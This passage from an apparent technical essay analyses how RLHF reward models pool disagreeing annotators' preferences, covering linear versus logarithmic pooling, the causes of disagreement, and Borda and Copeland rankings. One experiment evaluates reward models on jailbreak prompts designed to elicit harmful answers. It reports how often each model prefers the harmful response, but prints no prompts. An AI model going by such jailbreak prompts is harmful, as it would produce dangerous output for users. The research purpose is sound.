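Without eventwise independence, the pooled result can depend on how someone divides up the outcomes. This is a serious risk for a committee whose chair writes the agenda. The risk is smaller for a language model that pools over exact texts, since nobody chooses the list of outcomes, but pooling still penalizes compromises that can be worded in many ways. *On the Aggregation of Individual Probability Estimates*, a reply to Dalkey, also rejects his version of the axiom, arguing that a group's estimate may reasonably depend on which event is being estimated.

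For most developers, giving up eventwise independence therefore seems to do the least harm. The main exception is a developer who wants each group of annotators to receive a fixed share of the responses. Linear pooling guarantees that share, and such a developer can accept having to update before pooling.

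## Whether disagreement reflects error, private knowledge or values

The pooling rule that suits a group depends largely on why its members disagree. Annotators 1 and 2 favour opposite sides of a public question, and at least four explanations would fit their choices.

When two annotators disagree, one or both may be making mistakes. In that case there is a single correct reward and every choice is a noisy measurement of it, so the developer should fit one reward to everyone's comparisons. Extra annotators then help as extra measurements would. Random mistakes can leave the ranking of responses intact while shrinking the reward gaps. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, randomly swapped labels in HH-RLHF, Anthropic's public dataset of comparisons, and trained reward models on the result. Swapping 16% of the labels halved the average reward gap for a small model, while a larger model required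 33%. Careless annotation therefore keeps the trained model closer to the reference model, as a larger β would.

Alternatively, one annotator may know something the other doesn't, which is the reason to multiply their likelihoods. Developers may have private knowledge too. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes a survey of about 1,000 people on how the company's models should behave. Before changing its rules, the company weighed the answers against risks that people judging one prompt at a time could not see, such as large-scale political manipulation.

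The annotators may also have drawn different conclusions from the same evidence. That favours logarithmic pooling, which counts shared evidence only once.

Annotators may also disagree because they want different things. In that case there is no correct answer for their choices to track, and theorems about accuracy or independent evidence don't apply. A larger sample measures the division more precisely but doesn't reduce it. The developer has to find a compromise and decide whether a majority should prevail, whether a minority should get a share of the responses, and whether strong preferences should count for more. Logarithmic pooling minimises the annotators' average shortfall on the training objective, but no theorem about truth shows that this average is the right thing to minimise.

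### What annotators disagree about

Two people who choose between two responses at random agree half the time. The early RLHF projects that Korbak and colleagues cite reported agreement of 68% and 72%. For HH-RLHF, Wu cites 63% agreement between researchers and annotators. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) lists human agreement of 81% for MT-Bench and 66% for Chatbot Arena, two chatbot evaluations.

Agreement rates alone don't show why annotators disagree. Agreement of 68% arises if every annotator independently picks the better response 80% of the time, since 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. It also arises if 80% of annotators always pick one response and 20% always pick the other.

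In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) examined individual annotators' labels from two datasets previously released with only combined labels. MultiPref has four annotators for each of 10,000 pairs of responses, and HelpSteer2 has three to five for each of 12,000. Annotators preferred different responses in 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs, leaving out pairs where nobody had more than a slight preference. In 11% of MultiPref pairs and 15% of HelpSteer2 pairs, each response had at least one annotator who considered it significantly better.

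Three of the researchers then coded the causes of 50 disagreements from each dataset, often finding more than one cause per disagreement. Length was the most common, contributing to 38% of the MultiPref cases and 44% of the HelpSteer2 cases. Ambiguous prompts contributed to 20% and 22%, respectively. Errors in a response, which annotators may miss or weigh differently, contributed to 14% and 24%. The researchers conclude that most disagreement comes from individual preferences rather than annotators' mistakes.

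That conclusion goes a little beyond the evidence. The researchers inferred the causes from the texts, without asking the annotators. Their coding shows what the disagreements are about, but they did not test whether the same person would choose the same way again. Someone torn between a short answer and a long one might choose differently the next day.

### Inconsistency within one person

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) reports a direct test of whether annotators' preferences are stable. Ten people compared responses to questions they had once asked ChatGPT, then repeated 75 of the comparisons three days later without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same response both times in 68% of cases. The rate was 74% when they had originally considered their chosen response much better, and 59% when they had considered it slightly better.

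This 68% equals the agreement between different people in one of the early projects, but the two figures come from different tasks, and ten people are too few for a firm conclusion. If the task had been the same, inconsistency within each person would account for all the disagreement.

Other kinds of judgement are more stable. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), people rated how similar two responses were on a five-point scale. When they rated a pair again, their answers never moved by more than one point. But different people agreed only modestly about similarity of meaning, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.33, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. *Too Categorical to be Human* (2025) finds that people also depart from the consensus in consistent ways when they rate emotional situations. Each person's departures on half the situations correlated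 at 0.66 with their departures on the other half, though this may partly reflect habits in using the scale.

When language models stand in for annotators, their judgments vary both between repeated trials of the same model and between different models. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, a model's self-consistency across repeated trials was 86%, while agreement between different models was 76%.

Consistency also varies by topic. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026), Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues searched two datasets for people who had rated nearly the same thing more than once. In PRISM, where people score chatbot responses out of 100, 20% of such pairs differed by at least 15 points. One person scored the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100. The researchers examined 44 cases where someone gave clearly different scores to identical content. They judged that in 25 cases the person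 had no real preference, as with the greeting. In another 14, the person seemed to have formed a judgement on the spot, mostly about value-laden content. Because the researchers selected these cases for inconsistency, the counts don't show how common each kind is.

PluriHarms compared people's ratings of how harmful prompts were when the prompts meant the same thing but were worded differently. The two ratings were within 15 points 71% of the time and more than 30 points apart 17% of the time. Most people therefore had fairly stable views about harm, but a substantial minority of ratings depended on the wording.

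The more inconsistent half of annotators rated harm 13 points lower on average, and removing highly inconsistent annotators reversed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. If inconsistent annotators are biased in this way, adding more annotators will not average out the bias. However, people who rate almost everything near 100 have little room to be inconsistent, so the scale's upper limit may explain part of the pattern.

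### Differences within and between countries

In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) surveyed 15,000 people in nationally representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Participants chose among four responses to each of 20 everyday prompts. For most prompts, two of the responses contrasted either traditional with secular values or self-expression with security. A third was balanced, and the fourth was an ordinary response from a language model.

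In every country the typical person was close to balanced, but many people favoured each combination of values. Someone's country is therefore a poor guide to which response they want. Each person's score was based on only a few choices, so chance must account for some of the spread.

*PLURAL* (2026), a smaller comparison, also found division within countries. It estimated the probability that someone would prefer a value-aligned model to the original at 0.72 in India, 0.71 in Japan and 0.58 in Brazil. Even in India, more than a quarter of choices would favor the original.

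### Why one comparison per person is not enough

An even split between A and C can come from an indifferent group, from two opposed camps, or from people who would all rather not choose but whom the interface forces to pick one. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, prove that one anonymous choice per person cannot distinguish these cases, however many people answer. A related result in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) is that, without knowing who gave which answer, no method that minimises an average loss can reliably estimate how much reward gaps vary between annotators.

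As mentioned under voting rules, asking everyone twice separates an indifferent group from a divided one. The answers also measure how deep the division is. Code a choice of A as +1 and a choice of C as −1, and let m be one annotator's average over many repetitions. Two independent choices with averages m and m' differ with probability (1 − m·m')/2. For two people drawn at random, the expected value of m·m' is the square of the group's average. For one person asked twice, it is the average of m². Subtracting gives

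P(two people disagree) − P(one person disagrees with themselves) = τ/2,

where τ is the variance of m across annotators. Saravanan and colleagues call it persistent disagreement.

In a large group split evenly between people like annotator 1 and people like annotator 2, two randomly chosen people disagree about A and C half the time. One person asked twice gives different answers only 5% of the time, so τ is 0.89. If everyone is indifferent, both rates are 50% and τ is zero.

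The formula assumes that a person's repeated answers are independent, given their stable preference. People who remember their first answer may repeat it, which makes them look more consistent than they are. Detecting people who would rather not choose requires letting them abstain. In simulations, Saravanan and colleagues could reliably separate noise, persistent disagreement and hidden abstentions only when annotators answered repeatedly and could abstain.

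*Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2026) models a person as accumulating evidence for one response or the other until the evidence reaches a threshold. If everyone has the same threshold, a developer can recover the average preference of anonymous annotators from their choices and response times, which isn't possible from choices alone. But the average doesn't show whether annotators disagree because of error, private knowledge or values.

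Annotators who persistently disagree may hold different values, but they may also know different facts or understand the task differently. Someone who has read a fact-check will probably give the same answer twice, and so will someone who has misunderstood the instructions. Ghafouri and colleagues give the example of the word "helpful", which one annotator may take to mean informative and another emotionally supportive. Each can apply their own definition consistently.

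To separate the remaining explanations, a developer needs to change what the annotators know, or ask what they would prefer if particular facts were true. In the simplest cases, one would expect these results:

| Source of disagreement | One person answers twice | Everyone shares what they know | Everyone assumes the same facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random error | Answers vary | Answers still vary | Answers still vary |
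| Private knowledge | Answers stay the same | Disagreement shrinks | People agree |
| Different readings of shared evidence | Answers stay the same | Disagreement remains | People agree |
| Different values | Answers stay the same | Disagreement remains | Disagreement remains |

### Stated reasons and shared information

Asking annotators for their reasons can show whether they disagree about facts or about what a good response should do. *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) asked about 1,000 people from 19 countries to rank four responses to each prompt. Participants also rated possible criteria for a good response from −10 to 10, and could add their own. They wanted arguments for both sides on whether a universal basic income would help the US economy, and on average opposed a one-sided answer. The criteria conflicted on a prompt about polygyny in rural Senegal. One called for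 no moral or religious commentary unless the user asked for it, and another for relevant Islamic context.

In a follow-up study, people preferred the response that scored better on these criteria a little over 60% of the time.

People can also invent explanations for their choices. Wu asked 50 people to choose between two responses, then justify their choice. In 200 trials, the justification page secretly showed the response they had rejected. Participants failed to notice the swap 91% of the time, and some praised features of the rejected response. Developers should therefore treat stated reasons as evidence to check against further choices.

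Sharing information is a more direct test, though it can have mixed effects. In *Judgment Sieve*, Chen and Zhang (2023) had people rate the similarity of words and the toxicity of online comments, using a method that separates each person's uncertainty from differences between people. Among the 10% of items with the most individual uncertainty, extra context reduced that uncertainty by 21% for words and 26% for comments. Among the 10% with the most disagreement, guidelines that groups wrote after discussion reduced disagreement by 22% for words and 11% for comments.

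But giving context for every item increased disagreement by 2% for words and 4% for comments. More information can make people surer of their own views and move them further apart. The guidelines' success is also ambiguous, because people can apply the same rule without sharing the values behind it.

Someone who changes their mind after a discussion may have been persuaded by the arguments rather than by learning a fact they lacked. *Arguments that Alter Minds* (2025) finds that arguments written by language models changed people's judgments of how plausible answers to commonsense questions were. To test for private knowledge, a developer would have to share the facts with as little advocacy as possible.

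### Agreement for contradictory reasons

Annotators can prefer the same response even when their beliefs and values both differ, because the differences can cancel out. Suppose a user asks whether to support a new bypass around their town. Response D recommends it, and response E sets out the arguments on both sides. An annotator who is a shopkeeper, wants more visitors and expects the bypass to bring them may prefer D, and so may a retiree who wants fewer visitors and expects the bypass to keep them away.

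| | Shopkeeper | Retiree |
|---|---|---|
| Probability that visitor numbers rise | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Reward for D if they rise | 1 | −1 |
| Reward for D if they fall | −1 | 1 |
| Expected reward for D | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Reward for E in either case | 0.2 | 0.2 |

Both annotators prefer D. With a uniform reference model over the two responses and β = 1, each annotator's posterior gives D a probability of 0.65. Linear and logarithmic pooling therefore also give 0.65, and D wins a vote unanimously. Multiplicative pooling raises the probability to 0.77, as if the annotators had confirmed each other's evidence.

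Their evidence conflicts. If both started at 50% and then learned different things independently, combining their evidence brings the chance of more visitors back to 50%. At that probability, each would expect a reward of 0 from D and would prefer E. The economist and philosopher Philippe Mongin called this kind of agreement "spurious unanimity".

A developer could pool the annotators' beliefs and values separately. Any rule that treats the two annotators alike, and treats a rise and a fall in visitor numbers alike, gives a rise a probability of 0.5. D's average reward is 0 whether the numbers rise or fall, so the group chooses E, which has a reward of 0.2. This violates Pareto optimality, because both annotators prefer D.

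### Why pooling beliefs and values separately fails

In *The Impossibility of Bayesian Group Decision Making with Separate Aggregation of Beliefs and Values*, Hylland and Zeckhauser (1979) proved that this conflict is general. They required the group's probabilities to depend only on its members' probabilities, and its utilities only on its members' utilities. The rule for probabilities had to preserve unanimity, and the group could never choose an option when everyone preferred another. The only probability rules that meet these requirements are those that copy one person's probabilities.

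In a simplified two-person case, let the group's utility be a·u1 + b·u2, where a and b are non-negative weights. Suppose the group gives some event a probability p that differs from person 1's probability p1. Then some bet on the event has a positive expected value at p1 and a negative one at p. Consider an option that gives person 1 the utility of this bet and person 2 a tiny certain gain. Both people want it, but if a is positive and the gain is small enough, the group's expected utility is negative, so the group refuses.

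To respect every shared preference, the group's probability p must therefore equal the first person's probability p1, or the weight a on that person's utility must be 0. By the same argument, p must equal the second person's probability p2, or the weight b on that person's utility must be 0. If the two people's probabilities differ, at least one person's utility gets no weight, and the group adopts the other person's beliefs and values.

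The argument relies on options that affect the two utilities separately, so it fails when both people have the same values. In that case, the group can respect every shared preference by taking a linear average of their probabilities. If they have the same beliefs but different values, the group can use a weighted sum of their utilities. The conflict arises when they differ in both beliefs and values.

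Seidenfeld, Kadane and Schervish (1989), in *On the Shared Preferences of Two Bayesian Decision Makers*, dropped the assumption that the group pools beliefs and values separately. They considered two people who differ in both but agree that some outcome is better than another. The only complete Bayesian preferences that respect every strict preference the two share are those of one person or the other. Mongin (1995), in *Consistent Bayesian Aggregation*, studied larger groups and found that when beliefs and values are both diverse enough, Pareto conditions lead to dictatorship or, in their strongest form, to no solution.

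### What this means for Pareto optimality

One way out is to apply the Pareto requirement only when people agree on the relevant probabilities. *Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes* (Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler, 2004) shows that the group's utility is then a weighted sum of its members' utilities, and its probabilities are a weighted average of theirs, without anyone having to dictate. With equal weights, the group in the bypass example can choose E despite the unanimous preference for D, because that preference rests on contradictory beliefs.

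A defender of the full requirement can reply that overruling both people is paternalistic, since each knows what they want and neither has asked for protection from their own beliefs. This reply is stronger for people who choose for themselves than for annotators whose choices shape advice to others. Users will live with the actual effects of a bypass, and whether visitor numbers rise or fall, one of the annotators will have recommended it because of a false belief.

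Pareto optimality is a reasonable requirement when preferences don't depend on disputed facts, as in much of the disagreement about length and format that Zhang, Wang and colleagues found. When preferences do depend on disputed facts, a reward model may be right to rank the response every annotator prefers below an alternative. However, trained reward models can also violate the requirement for reasons unrelated to anyone's beliefs.

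The developer cannot tell which case applies from comparisons between D and E, even if the annotators repeat them many times. The developer could instead ask which response each annotator would choose if visitor numbers were certain to rise, and which if they were certain to fall. The shopkeeper and the retiree would disagree on both questions.

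## What a reward model fitted to pooled comparisons computes

Developers who use the standard method never explicitly choose a pooling rule. They put everyone's comparisons into one dataset, ignore who made each one, and fit a single reward model. The book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the canonical reward model as a Bradley–Terry model fitted by maximum likelihood. This procedure implies a specific pooling rule, which one can derive by following the likelihood through to the policy.

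### From many annotators to one policy

The likelihood of the dataset is the product of σ(r(preferred) − r(rejected)) over all recorded choices. Every factor uses the same r, whichever annotator made the choice, so the fit multiplies the annotators' likelihoods as if the annotators were independent and equally reliable sources of evidence about one shared reward.

All the choices between the same two responses contribute identical factors, so only the number of choices each way matters. Averaged over those choices, the loss for the pair is

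−P(y ≻ y')·log σ(r(y) − r(y')) − P(y' ≻ y)·log σ(r(y') − r(y)),

where P is the mean preference rate. This rate is a linear pool of the annotators' choice probabilities for that pair. The weights are the annotators' shares of the labels, so they reflect who did the most work. With equal shares, annotators 1 and 2 together prefer B to A at a rate of 0.610. If annotator 1 labels four times as many comparisons as annotator 2, the rate falls to 0.415, and A gets the highest reward instead of B.

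For a single pair, as An, Nakshbandi and Du (2026), in *Differential Voting*, note, the best reward gap is the log-odds of the mean rate, log(P/(1 − P)). With three or more responses, the gaps also have to be consistent with each other, and averages of Bradley–Terry annotators usually aren't. Suppose 90% of annotators have annotator 1's preferences and 10% have annotator 2's. The group's odds are 1.85 to 1 for A over B and 6.6 to 1 for B over C. A Bradley–Terry reward that matched both would put A over C at 12.2 to 1, but the group's actual odds are 7.2 to 1. The fit has to compromise:

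| | A over B | B over C | A over C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean preference rate | 0.650 | 0.869 | 0.878 |
| Rate predicted by the fitted reward | 0.626 | 0.845 | 0.901 |

When the reward can take any value for each response, fitting finds the Bradley–Terry rates closest to the mean preference rates. Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026) show in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* that the loss then exceeds its theoretical minimum by exactly the average KL divergence from the mean rates to the predicted ones. They also prove, under a mild bound on the rewards, that this divergence is at least proportional to the average squared inconsistency in the log-odds, with less weight on triples of responses that include a very one-sided pair.

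Training then exponentiates the fitted reward, which gives the policy π0·exp(r/β)/Z. In the running example, with the two annotators weighted equally and all pairs sampled equally often, A and C tie at 0.5 and B beats each at 0.610. These rates happen to fit the Bradley–Terry model exactly. B's reward is log(0.610/0.390) = 0.445 above the other two, and with a uniform reference model and β = 1 the policy falls between the linear and logarithmic pools:

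| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear pool | 0.360 | 0.280 | 0.360 |
| One reward fitted to all comparisons | 0.281 | 0.438 | 0.281 |
| Logarithmic pool | 0.229 | 0.542 | 0.229 |
| Multiplicative pool | 0.132 | 0.737 | 0.132 |

The standard fit favours B less than the logarithmic pool does because it averages the annotators' choice probabilities before taking log-odds. Annotator 2 prefers B to A by a reward gap of 2.64, and annotator 1 prefers A to B by 0.92. Logarithmic pooling keeps the full average gap of 0.86 in B's favour. The standard fit averages the probabilities of choosing B, 0.93 and 0.29, after the logistic curve has already compressed the stronger preference.

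With only two responses, a uniform reference model and β = 1, the standard fit gives the same result as linear pooling, because each annotator's posterior equals their choice probabilities. If A and B are the only responses, both methods give A a probability of 0.390. With more responses, the two methods give different results, and the standard fit need not lie between the linear and logarithmic pools. For the 90% and 10% groups, it gives A a probability of 0.586, below both the logarithmic pool's 0.614 and the linear pool's 0.632.

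The resemblance to linear pooling also disappears when β is small. In the running example at β = 0.1, the standard fit gives B a probability of 0.977, whereas the linear pool almost never produces B. The standard method averages the annotators' choices and then amplifies a single reward, instead of averaging their final policies as linear pooling does.

### Why the fitted reward ranks responses by Borda score

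Let D be the distribution from which the developer independently draws the two responses in each comparison. The Borda score of y is the probability that an annotator prefers it to a response drawn from D:

Borda(y) = Σ D(z)·P(y ≻ z),

where the sum runs over all responses z, and a comparison of y with itself counts as a tie.

If the reward can take any value for each response, the fitted reward ranks the responses exactly by their Borda scores. The proof starts from the derivative of the loss for one pair with respect to r(y), which is σ(r(y) − r(z)) − P(y ≻ z). At the optimum, the average of this over opponents must be zero for every y, so

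Σ D(z)·σ(r(y) − r(z)) = Borda(y).

The left side is the win rate the fitted model predicts for y, and it must equal y's actual win rate. If we define f(t) = Σ D(z)·σ(t − r(z)), the equation becomes f(r(y)) = Borda(y), with the same f for every response. Since σ is strictly increasing, so is f. Therefore r(y) > r(y') if and only if Borda(y) > Borda(y').

The proof requires a finite optimum, which doesn't exist if the responses split into two groups and every member of one always beats every member of the other. In that case, the fit keeps improving as the gap between the groups' rewards grows. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) adds a small penalty on squared rewards. For uniformly sampled pairs, the penalty guarantees a finite optimum and only adds another increasing term to f, so the ranking result still holds.

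Halpern and colleagues trace the matching condition to Ernst Zermelo, who published a method for rating players from tournament results in 1929. Bradley and Terry found it independently in 1952, as did Ford in 1957. They all assumed that a Bradley–Terry model had generated the results. Anderson and colleagues stated the Borda result in roughly its present form in 2009, and Siththaranjan and colleagues brought it to RLHF.

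The theorem implies that a response with a higher Borda score gets a higher reward, and therefore a higher ratio π(y)/π0(y), the factor by which training multiplies the response's probability. The policy also depends on the reference model π0, so a response with a high Borda score can still be rare if π0 hardly ever produces it.

A Borda score rewards broad acceptability, which helps B, the compromise, in the running example. Halpern and colleagues describe the usual criticism, that it can favour bland responses over distinctive ones that some people love and others hate. In an example from Maura-Rivero and colleagues, it ranks the majority's favourite second. Two people rank red above green above blue, and three rank blue above red above green. Blue is the favourite of three people in five and beats each other colour by three votes to two, but red wins seven pairwise votes in total, blue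 six and green two. With a uniform reference model, uniformly sampled pairs and β = 1, a model trained on the fitted reward would answer red 51% of the time, blue 38% and green 11%.

### Hidden context

Siththaranjan and colleagues treat disagreement between annotators as a case of hidden context, which is anything that affects a choice but is not an input to the reward model. Examples include the annotator's identity and, when a dataset mixes comparisons made under different instructions, the labelling instruction.

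One example is a chatbot that helps students apply to college. Most of its users come from wealthy families and slightly prefer responses that leave out the Pell Grant, an aid programme for low-income students. The poorer users badly need that information. Training on everyone's comparisons teaches the chatbot to leave the grant out, even though including it would give users higher utility on average.

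Borda scores differ from average utilities because they measure position in a ranking. If every annotator always picks the response they like better, and the developer samples responses uniformly, a response's Borda score is its average percentile in the annotators' rankings. An annotator's favourite response therefore counts the same whether they like it slightly more than the others or far more.

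In a synthetic test, the alternatives were numbers between 0 and 1. Below 0.8, everyone's utility equalled the number. At 0.8 and above, half the population got twice the number and half got nothing, so the average utility still equalled the number. The learned reward closely followed the Borda score and dropped sharply at 0.8. Alternatives at 0.4 and 0.9 both have a Borda score of 0.5, though the average utility at 0.9 is more than twice as high.

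Better data would not generally fix this. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the ranking by average utility from unlimited anonymous comparisons. They also prove that Borda scores can contradict average utility even when the majority agrees with it on every pair. For instance, suppose the three people in the colour example who prefer blue get utilities of 10 from blue, 2 from red and 1 from green, and the other two get 3 from red, 2 from green and 1 from blue. Average utility then ranks blue first at 6.4, red second at 2.4 and green last at 1.4. The majority agrees with this ranking on every pair, but the fitted reward still puts red first.

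The fitted reward ranks responses by average utility if each response's utility varies between people in the same way, independently of the other responses, and a mild condition also holds. These assumptions describe random error better than conflicts of value, in which the same people tend to gain or lose together.

Their experiment with language models used HH-RLHF, a dataset in which half the comparisons favor the more helpful response and half favor the more harmless one. They trained separate reward models on each half and on the full dataset, then tested them on pairs of responses to jailbreak prompts, which are designed to elicit harmful answers from a model.

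| Comparisons used for training | Prefers the harmful response | Picks the more helpful response on ordinary prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |

The combined model loses a little under half of the protection that training on harmlessness alone provided. It has to give each response one score, and the score for a helpful but harmful response mixes two conflicting standards.

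As a remedy, Siththaranjan and colleagues trained the reward model to output a distribution of scores for each response. The text explained 0.53 of the variation in scores on the combined data, compared with 0.89 for helpfulness alone and 0.77 for harmlessness alone. A developer can use such a drop to detect hidden context without knowing what it is. Siththaranjan and colleagues then ranked responses by a very low quantile of the distribution, so that a response ranks high only if it scores well in nearly every context. In one version, this cut the preference for harmful responses from 32.1% to 13.4%, with accuracy on ordinary prompts at 66.2%. Choosing a low quantile is also a pooling decision, and it brings back something like the near-veto of logarithmic pooling.

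The Borda result also shows how annotators can gain by misreporting. If annotator 1 always picks A over the alternatives, A's probability in the running example rises from 0.28 to 0.35, B's falls from 0.44 to 0.37, and annotator 1's true expected reward rises from −1.40 to −1.33. One of two annotators can move a mean rate by at most 0.5, so this gain is small compared with the gain under logarithmic pooling, where the same behaviour would push the pool towards A alone.

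### The standard fit and the pooling axioms

The standard fit preserves unanimity. If all annotators have the same choice probabilities, the mean rates equal those probabilities, so fitting to everyone gives the same reward as fitting to one annotator.

Fitting a reward model to pooled comparisons violates eventwise independence, since the policy gives B a probability of 0.438 when both annotators' posteriors give it 0.28. The mean rates satisfy a pairwise version of the axiom, because the rate for A over B depends only on how individuals choose between A and B. Projection then removes this property. For the 90% and 10% groups, the predicted rate for A over B is 0.626 instead of 0.650, and the difference comes entirely from comparisons that involve C.

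In *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF*, Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025) propose a related axiom called group preference matching. It requires the policy to be the average of the distributions that would suit each internally consistent group, weighted by group size. This is linear pooling over groups, and they show that the standard fit violates the axiom.

External Bayesianity fails too. Suppose everyone accepts the fact-check that halves the likelihood of C. The developer can update the finished policy, or ask the annotators to compare the responses again and refit the reward, and these two methods can give different policies.

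| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy before the evidence | 0.281 | 0.438 | 0.281 |
| Fit first, then update | 0.327 | 0.510 | 0.163 |
| Update first, then refit | 0.279 | 0.489 | 0.232 |

A and C started with equal probability, so evidence that halves C's likelihood should make A twice as probable as C, giving A 0.667 of their combined probability. After refitting, A gets only 0.547. As in the Nash learning example, the fact-check barely changes how often each annotator picks A over C. The mean rate rises only from 0.50 to 0.52, and the projection adds a little more to A's share because C also does worse against B. A's probability falls slightly, although the fact-check found nothing wrong with A.

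The failure comes from disagreement between the annotators. If both had the same rewards, the fact-check would lower the fitted reward for C by exactly log 2, and the order would not matter. Shared evidence therefore changes the standard fit least on the questions that divide people most. A developer who learns that a response is harmful should adjust the reward or the policy directly instead of relying on new comparisons to show the harm.

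Individualwise Bayesianity applies differently to the reward and the policy. If annotators share a reward r and make independent errors, multiplying their likelihoods is the correct way to learn it. Each label has the same effect on beliefs about r, whoever supplies it. B's lead of 0.445 over A has a standard error of about 0.2 with 100 comparisons between them and about 0.02 with 10,000.

Adding annotators in the same proportions doesn't make the policy more decisive. Ten annotators, half like annotator 1 and half like annotator 2, give the same mean rates as two, so B's probability stays at 0.438. Multiplicative pooling would raise it to 0.9996. Evidence that only one annotator has also doesn't count in full. If only annotator 1 reads the fact-check before the comparisons, C's probability falls from 0.281 to 0.271, whereas updating the finished policy on the fact-check would reduce it to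 0.163. As mentioned under multiplicative pooling, this is appropriate only if the annotators' evidence is about how good each response is, rather than which one is correct.

### Dependence on the sampled alternatives

A Borda score depends on which opponents the developer samples. In the colour example, let green make up a share g of the sampled responses, with red and blue sharing the rest equally. Red's Borda score minus blue's is then 0.5g − 0.1, so red gets the higher reward if green makes up more than a fifth of the samples, and blue does if green makes up less. The annotators' preferences are the same in both cases. Green's share affects the result because red beats green unanimously, while blue beats it only by three to two. Near-duplicates of one response can shift the result in the same way.

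Developers commonly sample the candidate responses from the model they are about to train, or from a related one. That model's output distribution therefore affects the fitted reward as well as serving as the prior. If all annotators' choices followed one shared Bradley–Terry reward, the choice of candidates would affect only the precision of the estimate. When annotators' rewards differ, the choice of candidates can also change which response gets the highest fitted reward.

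Comparing some pairs far more often than others causes a further problem, because each response then faces a different mix of opponents and the function f in the proof is no longer the same for all of them. Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024), in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, report that earlier counterexamples, in which a fitted reward contradicts a consistent majority ranking, relied on varying the number of comparisons between pairs.

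The loss in average utility may nonetheless be modest. Gölz and colleagues left open how badly standard training can do when the comparisons come from the reference model's own responses. *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* finds that training can then produce a model nearly as useful on average as the best possible one. When the compared responses come from a different distribution, some loss is unavoidable, but it is relatively moderate unless the mismatch is extreme. This supports drawing the candidates from the reference model, assuming that average utility is the right goal, though the ranking still depends on the candidates.

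### Majority-vote labels and Copeland's rule

Some developers collect several annotators' choices for each pair and keep only the majority's. The reward model is then fitted to a rate of 1 or 0 for each pair instead of the mean rate. With these values and uniformly sampled pairs, the Borda score in the proof above becomes the share of opponents that a response beats by a majority. Ranking by the number of majority wins is Copeland's rule, which Arthur Copeland proposed in 1951. Xiao and colleagues prove that reward models fitted to majority choices follow this rule, so a response that beats every other by a majority always comes first. In the colour example, blue wins two contests, red one and green none.

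Majority labels discard the size of each majority, including information the policy needs. If B beats A and C with 61% support, the labels record that B always wins. No finite reward fits these labels best, so B's reward keeps rising until a penalty stops it or training ends. How often the model produces B then depends on the penalty and the length of training, and a 61% majority has the same effect as a 99% majority. When majorities form a cycle, the labels can instead hide differences between the options. The 23 people from the section on voting rules give each of their three options one majority win, so majority labels lead to equal rewards, although the full vote counts would rank Z first, Y second and X third.

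This description assumes that the label reflects the majority of the whole population. In practice a panel may have three or five members. Suppose half the population resembles annotator 1 and half resembles annotator 2, and the developer draws a new panel for every comparison. The majority label then favours B over A more often than individuals do, but not always:

| Annotators per comparison | Labels that favour B over A | Policy's probability of B |
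|---|---|---|
| 1 | 61% | 0.44 |
| 3 | 66% | 0.49 |
| 5 | 70% | 0.54 |
| Very many | approaches 100% | approaches 1 |

With small panels, the method is still a Borda count, applied to exaggerated majorities. It approaches Copeland's rule only as the panels grow.

An and colleagues try to obtain Copeland's rule from individual labels by changing the loss. Their loss levels off once the reward gap is large, so widening the gap further barely lowers it, and a small penalty keeps the rewards finite. They prove that, on any single pair, it gives the higher reward to the response the majority prefers. With several responses, however, the sharp version of this loss leads to Kemeny's rule, which can give a different result. Each pair that the reward orders as the majority does contributes its margin of victory rather than a single win, so the best ranking is the one that agrees with the most individual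 judgements. For the 23 people, Kemeny's rule ranks Y first, while Copeland's rule gives a three-way tie.

It is unclear how common majority labels are in current pipelines. Halpern and colleagues write that many prominent deployments use them, but the works they cite as support were published between 2020 and 2024. Xiao and colleagues say that each comparison usually has just one annotator, because a second would double the cost. Neither paper reports how many pipelines use each approach.

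Xiao and colleagues see the use of a single annotator per pair as a reason for RLHF's success. With one label per pair, every preference rate is 1 or 0, so the standard fit and Copeland's rule coincide, and the reward matches any consistent ranking in the labels. But the "majority" for each pair is then just the one annotator who happened to label it. In the running example, suppose a different randomly drawn annotator labels each of the three pairs. B wins both its contests only 37% of the time, either A or C wins both of its contests 39% of the time, and the labels form a cycle in the remaining 24%. A reward model trained on many similar prompts would average over these chance outcomes, which brings back the mean preference rate and the Borda score.

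*HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes a dataset of more than 40,000 comparisons from the chip company NVIDIA. Three to five annotators rate each pair on a scale from −3, if the first response is much better, to 3, if the second is, with no zero. The developers keep the three ratings that agree most and discard the pair if those three differ by more than two points. Otherwise, they average the three ratings and round to the nearest whole number. They exclude pairs that round to zero when training the reward model. Two ratings of 1 and one of −1 therefore produce no training label, although a majority vote would have favoured the second response.

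Wang and colleagues introduced the filtering to remove outliers and overly subjective tasks, but it also removes strong minority objections. Suppose three annotators find the second response slightly better and two find the first much better. The five ratings average −0.6, which favours the first response. After filtering, the label is 1, which favours the second, and the two objectors' ratings are missing from the reward model's training data.

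## Unanimity, majority and duplicate responses in trained reward models

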